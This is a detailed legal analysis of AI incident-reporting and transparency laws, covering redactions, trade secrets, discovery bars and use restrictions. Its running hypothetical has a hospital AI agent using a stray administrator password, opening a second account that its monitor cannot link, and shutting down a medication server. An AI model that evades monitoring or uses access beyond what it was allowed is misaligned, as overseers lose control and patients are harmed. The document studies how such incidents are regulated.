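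Neither California's law nor New York's requires the developer to send anyone the full text or sets up a way to challenge a redaction. California's Attorney General could sue a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document and demand the redacted passages during the case, which is presumably why the law requires developers to keep them. But the Attorney General would first have to suspect, from a one-line justification, that a redaction was improper. New York's new office can write regulations and might use them to set up a quicker way to check redactions.

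The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give officials more access. It has one set of rules for documents that developers write and another for independent assessments of the largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, developers' documents | FRONTIER Act, independent assessments |
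|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a redaction | "Necessary" to protect a listed interest | Made to protect a listed interest | "Reasonably necessary" to protect a listed interest |
| Extra grounds | None | "Risk-prevention mechanisms" | "Risk-prevention mechanisms"; personal privacy |
| Justification in public version | Required | Required | Required |
| Full text kept for | Five years | At least five years | At least five years |
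| Who gets the full text | Nobody automatically | Under Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary; US Attorney General on request |
| Review of disputed redactions | None | None | Within 30 days |

The extra ground for redaction could let developers withhold much more. A developer might struggle to prove that its account-linking flaw was a trade secret, but how it monitors agents is plainly a "risk-prevention mechanism". Safety frameworks exist to describe such mechanisms, so a company that used this ground freely could publish a framework with most of its substance missing. The rules for developers' own documents do not require redactions to be necessary.

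The 30-day review applies only to the independent assessments. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can request a review of any redaction they think is too broad. The Under Secretary conducts the review, may read the full report privately, and must decide whether the redaction fits the permitted grounds. The bill does not specify what happens next, but publishing an improperly redacted assessment would violate the disclosure rule, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Journalists, researchers and injured people could not request a review, though they could try to persuade an attorney general to do so.

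The bill contradicts itself about a third document, the yearly audit of whether a developer followed its own framework. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The audit clause requires only a redacted copy, and even an official who asks for the report gets it redacted. It would be strange to give the government less access to an audit than to the company's own account of itself, and the sponsors could resolve the contradiction in one sentence.

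The auditors would see everything, but the developer could require them to read sensitive files on its premises without taking notes or copies. This is often a better way to protect a secret than redaction because an independent party still reads the evidence.

### Waymo and Tesla

Makers of self-driving and driver-assistance systems have faced the same disputes for several years. In January 2022 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Someone had requested Waymo's application for a permit to operate driverless cars and its correspondence with the department. The department invited Waymo to black out its trade secrets and released the redacted version. When the requester objected to the redactions, the department told Waymo it would need a court order to keep them.

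The disputed passages included answers about how Waymo's cars handle difficult driving conditions, when they need human help and how the company analyses collisions. Waymo argued that competitors could learn from the passages, and that companies would hesitate to invest in California if the state released such material. A judge in Sacramento granted a preliminary injunction that February.

Waymo won this order, but it is weak evidence that safety information is generally a trade secret, because a preliminary order doesn't finally decide what qualifies and the department had little reason to fight for the requester. The same could easily happen with AI. An agency that needs a developer's cooperation may prefer to let the company and the requester argue in court, where the company can usually spend more.

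Tesla redacted accounts of actual crashes. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance or self-driving systems, and it publishes the data. A company could claim confidentiality for the narrative of what happened, the version of the system and whether the car was being used in the conditions the system was built for. Tesla routinely claimed all three. Its cars accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes reported in the first release, partly because they send crash data to the company automatically. So for most of the crashes in that release, the public could see that a Tesla had crashed but couldn't read an account of what happened.

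When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing information, Tesla argued that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. That argument is plausible for version numbers, which a rival could match with crash rates, but less convincing for a statement that a car hit a stationary fire engine, which the fire crew already knows. Waymo, despite its lawsuit, has generally left its own crash narratives readable in the same federal data. This suggests that companies can publish such narratives and stay in business, though it doesn't prove that the narratives have no commercial value.

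NHTSA's form separated facts that nobody could redact, such as the date and the severity of the injuries, from fields that a company could claim were secret. California's AI incident form does not separate them because the whole report is exempt from public records requests.

### Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment

The most important redactions in AI so far did not result from any reporting law. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. In 2026 it spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models.

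METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But readers cannot check much of the reasoning. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

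The missing material came from a report of about 100 pages. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says this material included the analysis of what might slow further progress and even the detailed list of data METR had seen. METR still published an estimate based on benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case was stronger than the one METR could make in public.

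Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap. METR was warning about the danger of fast progress, and helping rivals go faster would add to that danger.

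This is a reasonable argument, and information about how to speed up AI research is close to a textbook trade secret, because it has obvious value to competitors and Anthropic has kept it from them. But Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to make the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which ones it would have made if it had cared only about safety.

METR could not prevent the redactions, but it had kept the right to disclose that they existed and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. No AI law requires this much disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must describe and justify a redaction but doesn't have to tell readers whether the missing passage supports or weakens the document's main conclusion.

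Redactions can differ greatly in how much they matter. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the published version left out some details of a safety checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of this affected the conclusions. A reader who knew only that both reports contained redactions could not have known that the METR report had lost some background while the other had lost most of its best evidence.

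METR also compared public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under a factor of two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

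Anthropic used a factor of two as a warning sign of accelerating progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe at the time. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

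Redaction rules do little to stop a company from leaving doubts out of the public version of a report. The company can omit a doubt when it writes that version, and then it has no redaction to justify. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. A public statement that is slightly more confident than the private one would often be lawful.

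A company can also keep evidence in a separate document that it never publishes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a private supplement from Anthropic that included results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The FRONTIER Act's rules for independent assessments treat information moved to a confidential annex like a redaction, which the public version must describe and justify, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

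Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a heavily redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material. Companies generally cannot legally refuse a congressional subpoena because it asks for trade secrets, although committees often negotiate over who may read sensitive material.

### Whether safety findings are trade secrets

Courts have given different answers on whether test results are trade secrets, depending on which definition they use. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the D.C. Circuit held that a trade secret under FOIA must be something a company uses to make its product, such as a formula or process. Studies of the safety and effectiveness of artificial lenses implanted in the eye therefore did not qualify, though they might still be confidential commercial information, which Exemption 4 also protects. The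 pesticide studies in *Monsanto* did count as trade secrets under the broader definition in state law.

Both definitions make it hard to claim that the basic facts of an incident are secret. The fact that an agent used a stolen password and a patient was injured does not describe a process for making anything. Competitors would gain little from learning it, and the hospital already knows it. Trade-secret law does not protect a company from bad publicity or a stronger lawsuit against it. The alarm patterns in the appendix are easier to claim as secret because a rival could build them into its own product.

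Other federal safety laws avoid disputes over trade secrets by specifying in advance what companies can't withhold from the public. The Clean Air Act does not let a factory keep its emissions data secret, and the Toxic Substances Control Act generally denies confidential treatment to health and safety studies of chemicals but still protects details of how a company makes the chemicals. None of the AI laws contains such a rule. A similar clause for AI could require developers to disclose what harm occurred, which kind of safeguard failed and whether they have fixed it, but let them withhold the detection rules and the code.

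Developers could fairly reply that AI safeguards are a harder case than chemicals. Publishing the finding that a pesticide causes cancer does not make it more dangerous, but attackers who read that a monitor can't connect two accounts will know to open a second one. The same trick may work on other companies' agents, and future models could learn it if the description ends up in their training data. A developer may therefore be right to redact a passage even when it has no commercial value, and the laws allow such redactions on cybersecurity or public safety grounds.

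But this justification often expires. Once the developer has fixed its monitor and warned other companies, the description is much less useful to attackers, while researchers could still learn from it. People who find security flaws in ordinary software commonly give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair them before publishing the details. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act all require developers to keep the redacted text for years, but none requires them to restore it once the reason for redacting it no longer applies.

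## Keeping reports out of lawsuits

Once the injured patient sues, their lawyer can demand the developer's copy of the incident report in discovery, without asking any government for it. An exemption from public-records requests does not prevent this, because the developer must generally hand over anything relevant that is not privileged. Its account of how its agent shut down the medication server is clearly relevant.

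The developer would need an evidentiary bar to refuse. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not contain one, but Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act does, and that bar would apply in both state and federal courts.

### What a court could order under state law

Suppose the patient sues in California, where the developer is based. Under California *Government Code section 7920.200*, the state's public-records law does not affect litigants' discovery rights.

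In *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000), a bankruptcy trustee had sued Stuart Marylander, a former hospital executive, over a company's purchase of two hospitals for allegedly far more than they were worth. Marylander wanted memos that state officials had written for the Governor's office about the company's troubles. The state refused because the public-records law exempts the Governor's correspondence. The California Court of Appeal held that this exemption did not make the memos privileged. Anyone can make a public-records request, even out of idle curiosity, but a litigant has a stronger claim to the documents. The trial judge therefore had to weigh Marylander's need for the memos against the state's reasons for keeping them confidential.

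Those memos were in the state's files, but *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961) concerned a company's own copies. The Census Bureau had to keep companies' survey answers confidential, so the Federal Trade Commission demanded the copies that St. Regis had kept, and the US Supreme Court sided with the commission. Congress amended the census law the next year to protect such copies. Some other federal statutes also protect them. For example, a transport-statistics law makes a copy that an individual respondent has kept "immune from legal process", and 42 USC 3789g protects certain criminal-justice research data "and copies thereof". The state AI laws contain nothing similar.

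California's *Public Utilities Code section 315* keeps accident reports that utilities file with their regulator out of evidence in suits for damages. *Vehicle Code section 20013* keeps certain traffic accident reports out of civil and criminal trials, although a certificate can still prove that someone filed one. Because the legislature wrote these bars expressly, a judge would be unlikely to read a similar rule into SB 53, which mentions only the records law.

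Even an explicit protection may not cover everything in a report. In 1984 a man suing California over a dangerous highway asked for information from the state's confidential reports of other accidents. The California Supreme Court held that he could obtain it in discovery if it did not identify the people who had made the reports.

The patient would be in much the same position in Illinois. The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed does not let individuals sue over violations of it, so the patient could not claim damages merely because the developer reported late. But the act leaves existing rights and remedies unchanged, so the patient could still sue for negligence or a defective product, with ordinary discovery. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* likewise creates no private right to sue under the RAISE Act, and it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible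 for the harm. In the hospital case, the developer would presumably blame whoever left an administrator's password in an old file.

California's emergency office could try to protect its own copy of the report with the state's official-information privilege. *Evidence Code section 1040* applies this privilege to information that a public employee acquired in confidence on the job and that has not been officially made public. If a state or federal statute forbids disclosure, the public body can refuse outright. Otherwise, the judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need for disclosure in the interest of justice. SB 53 does not forbid officials to disclose incident reports, so a judge would probably apply the balancing test.

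The office might well win, because the patient's lawyer can get the same document from the developer. For the same reason, winning would not help the developer much.

Section 1040 also lets a public body "prevent another from disclosing" official information. The developer can't claim this privilege itself, because only someone the public body has authorised can, but it might ask the office to claim the privilege over the developer's own copy. That claim looks weak, because the developer knew what had happened before any official did.

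Litigants sometimes fail to obtain confidential records from state agencies. Horvitz & Levy's *Privacy rights mostly foreclose litigation discovery* (2026) describes California's lawsuit against drug companies over opioid marketing. The court held that privacy rights mostly blocked discovery of state agencies' non-public records about health professionals who were not part of the lawsuit. A company's report about its own product raises much weaker privacy concerns.

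The developer would still have some general protections. A judge could order the patient's lawyer to keep the safeguards appendix secret and use it only in the case. California also excludes evidence of later repairs when it is offered to prove negligence, to avoid discouraging companies from fixing hazards. That rule could keep out evidence of the developer's decision to make its monitor link accounts. But the state's supreme court held in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products. The rule also covers only the repair itself, not an account of what went wrong.

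### The bar in Moran's bill

Paragraph (d)(4)(A) of the bill that Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would give the developer much more protection. Its opening phrase, "a report submitted under this section", includes the follow-up reports that developers must send as they learn more. The bill does not mention copies, but a judge would probably include the developer's own copy, because a bar on discovery would achieve little if it left that copy out. After *St. Regis*, it would be safer for the bill to cover copies explicitly.

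The reference to "this section" creates a larger gap, because it limits the protection to reports made under the federal act. The bill leaves state reporting duties in place. If it had been law in February 2027, the developer would have reported to the Commerce Department and to Illinois, New York and California. The patient's lawyer could not get the federal report but could ask for the Illinois one, even if the two were identical.

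States could partly close the gap by accepting the federal report instead of requiring their own. California might be able to, since the seven-day deadline in Moran's bill is shorter than its own 15-day deadline. Illinois probably could not, because it can accept a federal system only if that system also requires independent audits, and Moran's bill requires none. New York would still require a copy of the federal report, although the developer could argue that the federal bar covers that copy.

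The bar extends to any communication or material "created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report". This would normally cover drafts, the email that accompanied the report, and an interview in which the drafting team asked an engineer what to write. It would not cover notes that engineers made while trying to restart the hospital's server, because those had another purpose. If the developer used one draft to prepare both its federal and its Illinois reports, the patient's lawyer could argue that the federal report was not the draft's "sole purpose" and that the developer must hand the draft over. The developer would reply that reporting to government is a single purpose, but the bill refers to "such a report", meaning the federal one.

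These documents may not be "received in evidence, subjected to discovery, or otherwise used". The ban on evidence keeps a report from the jury, but without the ban on discovery, a lawyer might still be able to read it and look for leads. "Otherwise used" presumably covers uses of a leaked copy, such as quoting it in a complaint or confronting a witness with it.

The paragraph's heading refers only to civil actions and administrative proceedings, but the text also covers criminal cases. Courts normally follow the text when it is clear, so a prosecutor who charged the developer with a crime over the patient's injury could not use the report either, even if it contained the best evidence of what the company knew.

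The bar applies only in proceedings "against the covered model developer that submitted the report". If the patient sued only the hospital, the bar would not apply, and either side could seek the developer's report. The patient's lawyer could learn from the report which engineers to question, then bring a second case against the developer. The developer could ask the first judge to forbid the lawyer from using the report elsewhere. If the hospital brought the developer into the first case to make it share the damages, the bar would probably apply to that claim. The judge would then have to exclude the report from one part of the trial while allowing it in another.

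The bill protects the company that files a report, but it does not clearly protect the people who run the company or wrote the report. If prosecutors charged an executive personally, for example, the executive would not be "the covered model developer."

Rep. Nathaniel Moran's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, emphasizes that the bill would protect sensitive information and encourage good-faith reporting. It doesn't mention that the bill would also keep reports out of lawsuits, which may be the bill's most valuable protection for developers.

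### The independent-source rule

The bill does not make a developer immune from liability for what it reports. Under paragraph (d)(4)(C)(iii), the restrictions do not affect anyone's liability if it can be established from "information obtained independently of the report". The patient can still win using medical records, server logs and the testimony of nurses and engineers.

It is less clear what happens if the report leads a lawyer to other evidence. Suppose somebody leaks the report, which mentions that the agent created a second account, and the patient's lawyer then asks for that account's logs. The logs existed before the report, but without it the lawyer might not have known to ask for them.

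The developer could cite *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). The Supreme Court held there that prosecutors who force a witness to testify under immunity may not use the testimony even as a source of leads, and must prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. If the same rule applied here, the lawyer might not be able to use the logs.

That would probably read too much into Moran's bill. *Kastigar* protects people's constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, which corporations do not have. The bill bars only reports and material created solely to prepare or submit them, and the logs are neither. But the developer could base an argument on the words "otherwise used", and the bill does not specify which side must prove that evidence is independent.

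Congress has already written a clearer rule in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). That law has a bar very similar to Moran's, including the "sole purpose" test, but adds that nothing in it creates "a defense to discovery" for any record that fails the test. If Moran's bill included that sentence, the patient's lawyer could get the logs no matter how they came to light.

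### CIRCIA

CIRCIA will require companies in critical sectors, including healthcare, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties have not started because they depend on a rule that is not yet final. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and then set a target of May 2026. It also missed its later September target, and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. The White House was still reviewing the rule on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Courts have therefore had no mandatory CIRCIA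 reports on which to test the wording that Moran's bill resembles.

CIRCIA's bar is broader than Moran's in that it applies in any proceeding before a court or regulator, whoever the defendant is. If the rule were in force by February 2027, the hospital might have to report the loss of its server to CISA. The patient could not use that report against the hospital, the maintenance firm or the developer.

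CIRCIA also stops people from suing a company merely for submitting a required report. Moran's bill has no such protection. If the developer's federal report described the maintenance firm's systems, the firm could claim that the developer had broken a confidentiality agreement. The developer would have a good defence under Moran's bill, since the law required it to report, but CIRCIA would go further by requiring a judge to dismiss the claim promptly.

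The two laws protect companies in different positions. A hospital that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of a crime, while an AI developer may be reporting that its own product injured someone. The injured person loses more when the developer's report is kept out of court, because the developer is the likely defendant.

### Accident investigations and highway data

Aviation has a much older bar, but it mainly protects what the government writes. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody may use a National Transportation Safety Board report about an accident in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. This stops juries from simply adopting the board's view of what caused a crash. The board's regulations distinguish these reports, which give its conclusions about the cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. Investigators can also testify about what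 they saw, but not about who was to blame.

A stricter rule covers accidents at sea. The U.S. Code's *Information barred in legal proceedings* keeps Coast Guard casualty reports, even their findings of fact, out of both evidence and discovery, except in the federal government's own administrative proceedings. The aviation and marine bars are weak precedents for protecting a company's account of its own conduct, because both protect reports written by public investigators.

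Highway law is closer to Moran's bill, because it protects governments that study the dangers of roads they may be liable for. To get certain federal safety money, states and counties must identify their most dangerous roads. They worried that crash victims would use the resulting studies against them, so Congress passed 23 U.S.C. 409, which keeps such material out of federal and state courts.

Congress had to amend the law twice. CaseBriefsCo's *Pierce County, Washington v. Guillen* explains that some courts had applied it only at trial, so lawyers could still get the documents in discovery. Congress extended the law to cover discovery in 1991. Other courts protected only documents that an agency had created for the safety programme, not existing records it had gathered, so in 1995 Congress extended the law to cover material that an agency had "collected".

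The main test of the law came after Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a crash in July 1996 at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington. The county had applied months earlier for federal money to make the intersection safer. Her husband, Ignacio Guillen, sued and asked for records of earlier accidents there. Washington's highest court ordered the county to hand over records, holding that Congress had no power to keep them out of a state court.

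The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). The justices held that Congress could pass the law under its power to regulate interstate commerce, which includes making roads safer. Congress could reasonably believe that local governments would collect better information and discuss it more candidly if the information could not be used against them. Moran's bill would probably survive the same challenge because developers sell their models across state lines, though the Court relied partly on Congress's specific power over the channels of commerce, such as roads.

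Guillen still gained something, because the Court read the bar narrowly. A crash report that the sheriff had written for police work was still available from the sheriff, but the copy that the public works department had collected for its funding application was not. The Justice Department (2002) had proposed this distinction in its brief. The justices found no sign that Congress wanted to leave crash victims worse off than if the funding programme had never existed.

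That principle helps interpret Moran's bill. If Congress had never required incident reports, the developer's federal report would not exist, so a patient who can't get it loses nothing they would otherwise have had. But the developer would still have had logs and would probably have investigated the injury. A court that followed *Guillen* would be reluctant to let the developer hide that investigation by calling it preparation for a report.

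Moran's wording is also narrower than the highway law's. It protects material created for the report, but not material collected for it. If the developer attached its server logs to the federal report, the attached copy would be protected, but the original logs would not.

### Hospital records with two purposes

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 has produced the most relevant disputes. It lets hospitals send accounts of medical errors to patient safety organisations, outside bodies that look for patterns and advise on prevention. Courts may not admit this "patient safety work product" in evidence or order hospitals to disclose it. The Act makes a few exceptions, including one for evidence of a crime, but Moran's bill has no exception for crimes.

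The act does not protect medical records or information that exists separately from the hospital's safety-reporting system. Sending a copy to a patient safety organisation does not make such information privileged. But many states also require hospitals to write incident reports, and hospitals often wrote one report for both the state and the safety-reporting system and claimed that it was privileged.

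In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who had died after spinal surgery asked for a nurse's incident report. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover information that state rules required the hospital to record. The court softened its position two years later in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, holding that a hospital could keep such information within its protected system if it had met its state reporting duties in some other way.

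The federal health department said in 2016 guidance that records a hospital makes to satisfy other legal duties are not protected. The Florida Supreme Court took a similar view in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of medical errors, and the court held that the hospital couldn't defeat this right by putting records that state law required into its federal reporting system.

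Other courts have ruled for hospitals. An Illinois appeals court upheld the privilege for a hospital's incident reports in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018). In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a document can be privileged even if reporting to a patient safety organisation was not its sole purpose, because the text of the 2005 act contains no such requirement.

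Moran's bill does contain them, so developers could not rely on the reasoning in *BayCare* to protect a document that served two purposes. Based on the Kentucky and Florida cases, plaintiffs would likely argue that a record required by Illinois law does not become secret just because the developer also used it for a federal report.

In the Chicago patient's case, the 2005 act would probably also prevent the lawyer from getting the hospital's own analysis of the second dose of blood thinner, if the hospital had written it for a patient safety organisation. The lawyer could still get the patient's chart.

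### Which documents the patient could get

Suppose Moran's bill had been law in February 2027 and the patient had sued the developer in California. Two weeks after the injury, the developer's head of safety also showed its board a slide that summarised the report and estimated the cost of repairing the monitor.

| Evidence | California law now | With Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Filed incident report | Reachable | Federal report barred; state reports reachable |
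| Early draft | Reachable unless privileged | Barred if written solely for the federal report |
| Server logs | Reachable | Reachable |
| Engineer's testimony | Reachable, except for privileged communications | Same, but communications made solely for the federal report also barred |
| Board slide | Reachable unless privileged | Probably reachable, perhaps without passages copied from the federal report |

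The bill could matter most for the draft. If a jury read the engineer's sentence about what the team had known since December, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury.

Without the draft, the lawyer could still ask the engineer under oath when the team found out. The lawyer could also demand the team's emails and test results from December, which cannot have been prepared for a report about something that happened in February. If those records show when the team found out, losing the draft matters little to the patient's case. But if the team only discussed the problem in conversation and the engineer no longer remembers when, the draft may be the only written proof. Under Moran's bill, the lawyer could not even show it to the engineer to challenge a claim to have forgotten.

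Whether the bill protects this draft depends on how the developer organised its work. The developer used the same draft for several governments, so it probably had more than one purpose. A more careful company would write the federal report separately and keep candid remarks out of anything it prepared for Illinois.

The patient's lawyer could normally obtain the board slide because it was meant to inform the directors and help them decide what to spend. If the head of safety had instead shown the board a slide solely to get its approval of the federal report, the developer could claim that the slide was part of preparing the report. The same estimate of repair costs might appear on both slides. A judge would have to decide what each slide was for, probably after reading it privately and hearing from the people involved. Companies would therefore have a reason to label as much as possible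 "prepared for the Commerce Department". The label would not decide the question, but the patient's lawyer would have to challenge it without having seen the document.

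## Limits on using reports for regulation and enforcement

Under Illinois law, the Attorney General directly receives a copy of a developer's incident report, so the office doesn't need discovery to read it. If the report suggests that the developer broke the law, nothing in the state's AI act stops the Attorney General from using it to sue.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would stop governments from using information in a federal report for regulation or enforcement. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such use restriction.

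### How far the protection can reach

A plain use restriction covers only the reported information. An agency that reads the hospital report can't use the report in a complaint, but it can demand the server logs and use those. A derivative-use restriction also covers the logs if the report led the agency to them. Immunity is the broadest protection because the developer can't be punished for the shutdown, however strong the other evidence is.

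The prosecution of Oliver North shows how much a derivative-use restriction can hinder the government. North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on national television in 1987. Federal law barred prosecutors from using that testimony or anything derived from it, so they sealed the evidence they already had and avoided the broadcasts. A jury convicted North on three counts, but in 1990 the D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside, mainly because the trial judge had not made sure that the witnesses' evidence was not influenced by what they had heard North say. The prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

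Governments offer immunity mostly when they badly need someone to come forward. For example, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess to the US Justice Department can avoid criminal charges, and aviation regulators waive penalties for some violations that pilots promptly report.

The Constitution gives an AI company none of these protections. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no right against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that a company's president must hand over its records even if they incriminate the president. A company therefore could not refuse to file an incident report on the ground that the report would incriminate it, though an engineer could refuse to answer an investigator's questions on that ground. Any protection for the company must come from a statute or, less securely, from an agency's promise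 not to enforce.

### The ban in Moran's bill

Paragraph (d)(4)(B) of the bill that Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives bars federal, state and local governments from using information submitted under the same section "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against, the covered model developer". The Commerce Department may share reports with other agencies, including law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but the restriction applies to them too.

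The ban protects only the developer. If the developer reports that the agent found an administrator's password in an old file, the federal health department could use that to investigate whether the hospital or its maintenance firm had protected patient data properly. The developer's customers may object that its confidential report can be used against them.

The ban's effect on the report that Illinois received under its own law is harder to predict. The developer could argue that the federal ban covers the information everywhere because it also gave that information to the Commerce Department. Illinois would cite the bill's independent-source rule, since the state obtained its copy under a separate legal duty. Illinois has the better argument, because the bill leaves state reporting laws in place and gives no sign that a federal filing should disable them. But the developer's reading isn't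 frivolous, and it would give a company a reason to report to the federal government first.

That rule also leaves unclear whether the ban covers derivative use, meaning the use of a report to find other evidence. The uncertainty is worse for an agency than for a patient's lawyer, who would normally see the federal report only if somebody leaked it. The agency's officials may have read the report as part of their job, so the developer could challenge almost any evidence they collected afterwards.

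A careful agency could keep its enforcement staff away from the reports, and date and seal any evidence it already had. That would be awkward at the Commerce Department, which would receive the reports, respond to those describing dangers and penalise late ones. It would be easier at the Federal Trade Commission, which could decline to receive copies, though it would then know less about the companies it oversees.

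### The exceptions for prevention and late reports

The first exception lets any agency use reported information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Officials could warn other hospitals or tell other developers about the account-linking flaw. An agency with the necessary legal power could probably also order the developer to fix its monitor before selling the agent to more hospitals.

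It is more doubtful that this exception allows fines. An agency could argue that every fine helps prevent future risks by deterring carelessness. But accepting that argument would leave little of the ban on enforcement actions, and courts avoid reading an exception so broadly that it cancels the rule. A judge would probably distinguish an order that removes a continuing danger from a penalty for an injury that has already happened.

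The other exception allows the government to use a report to enforce the bill's own requirements. Without it, the Commerce Department could not use a report's date to show that the developer had filed it late. However, the exception could expose developers to punishment for the kind of candour the bill is supposed to encourage.

One example is the engineer's draft sentence about what the team had known since December. If Moran's bill had been in force that winter, and on 1 December the team had seen the agent use stray passwords outside any test, the developer would have had seven days, until 8 December, to report it. If it had first reported in mid-February, 70 days late, the maximum penalty would have been $140 million, or $2 million a day. The department would have had to consider whether the developer acted in good faith and how much it was to blame, so the actual penalty would presumably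 have been far lower.

Leaving the sentence out wouldn't solve the problem, because a report must include known safeguard failures. The developer would have to either admit that it should have reported in December or file an incomplete report in February, and the use restriction wouldn't help it in either case.

The evidentiary bar in Moran's bill could also keep a false report out of the trial of a developer charged with lying in it. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime under a general law, 18 U.S.C. 1001. A prosecution under that law would not enforce the requirements of Moran's bill, so the bill's exception for enforcing them might not apply. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and could fix it by adding false statements to the exceptions.

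### Whether an agency may write a new rule

Regulators often write rules after reading about accidents. Suppose the health department read the hospital report and several like it, then proposed requiring any AI agent used in a hospital to have a monitor that links accounts. Moran's bill is unclear about whether this would be legal.

The literal text favours the developer, since a rule that binds every company also regulates the one that reported. But it would make little sense for an agency to exempt a company from a safety rule because that company's product had revealed the need for it. The department could also rely on the exception for preventing risks to public safety, since safety rules serve that purpose. Despite these good arguments, a developer that disliked the rule would have an obvious ground for challenging it.

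The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars governments from using the information it covers to regulate a company's lawful activities. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on mandatory cyber incident reports, has a similar ban. Both laws still allow the information to "inform the development or implementation of regulations" about information systems if the agency already has authority over cybersecurity threats. Moran's bill resembles CIRCIA in other places but has no equivalent provision, and a judge might infer that its sponsors left the permission out on purpose.

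Even with that permission, an agency would have trouble basing a rule on secret reports. Federal administrative law generally requires agencies to let the public see and comment on the important data behind a proposed rule. Moran's bill exempts the reports from public-records requests, so the department would have to publish an anonymised summary or find evidence elsewhere.

### The cybersecurity laws

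The 2015 act is narrower than Moran's bill in several ways. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are mostly technical details such as the address an attack came from or the method it used. Sharing them is voluntary. The act also lets the government use the shared information to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud and the theft of trade secrets.

The clause's most important limit is the word "lawful". A company that reports an attack keeps the right to run its ordinary business, but the clause doesn't promise to protect anything illegal the company was doing. Moran's ban has no such limit, so it would stop the government from using the federal report to prove that the developer had broken a consumer-protection law.

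The 2015 act also has an expiry date, which Moran's bill does not. Congress let the act lapse on 30 September 2025, then revived it in November as part of the deal that ended a government shutdown. It lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, until Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. Information that companies share before an expiry stays protected, but anything they share afterwards has this protection only if Congress renews the act again. A lawyer deciding in a hurry whether a client should disclose an attack would therefore have to check first whether the act is still in force.

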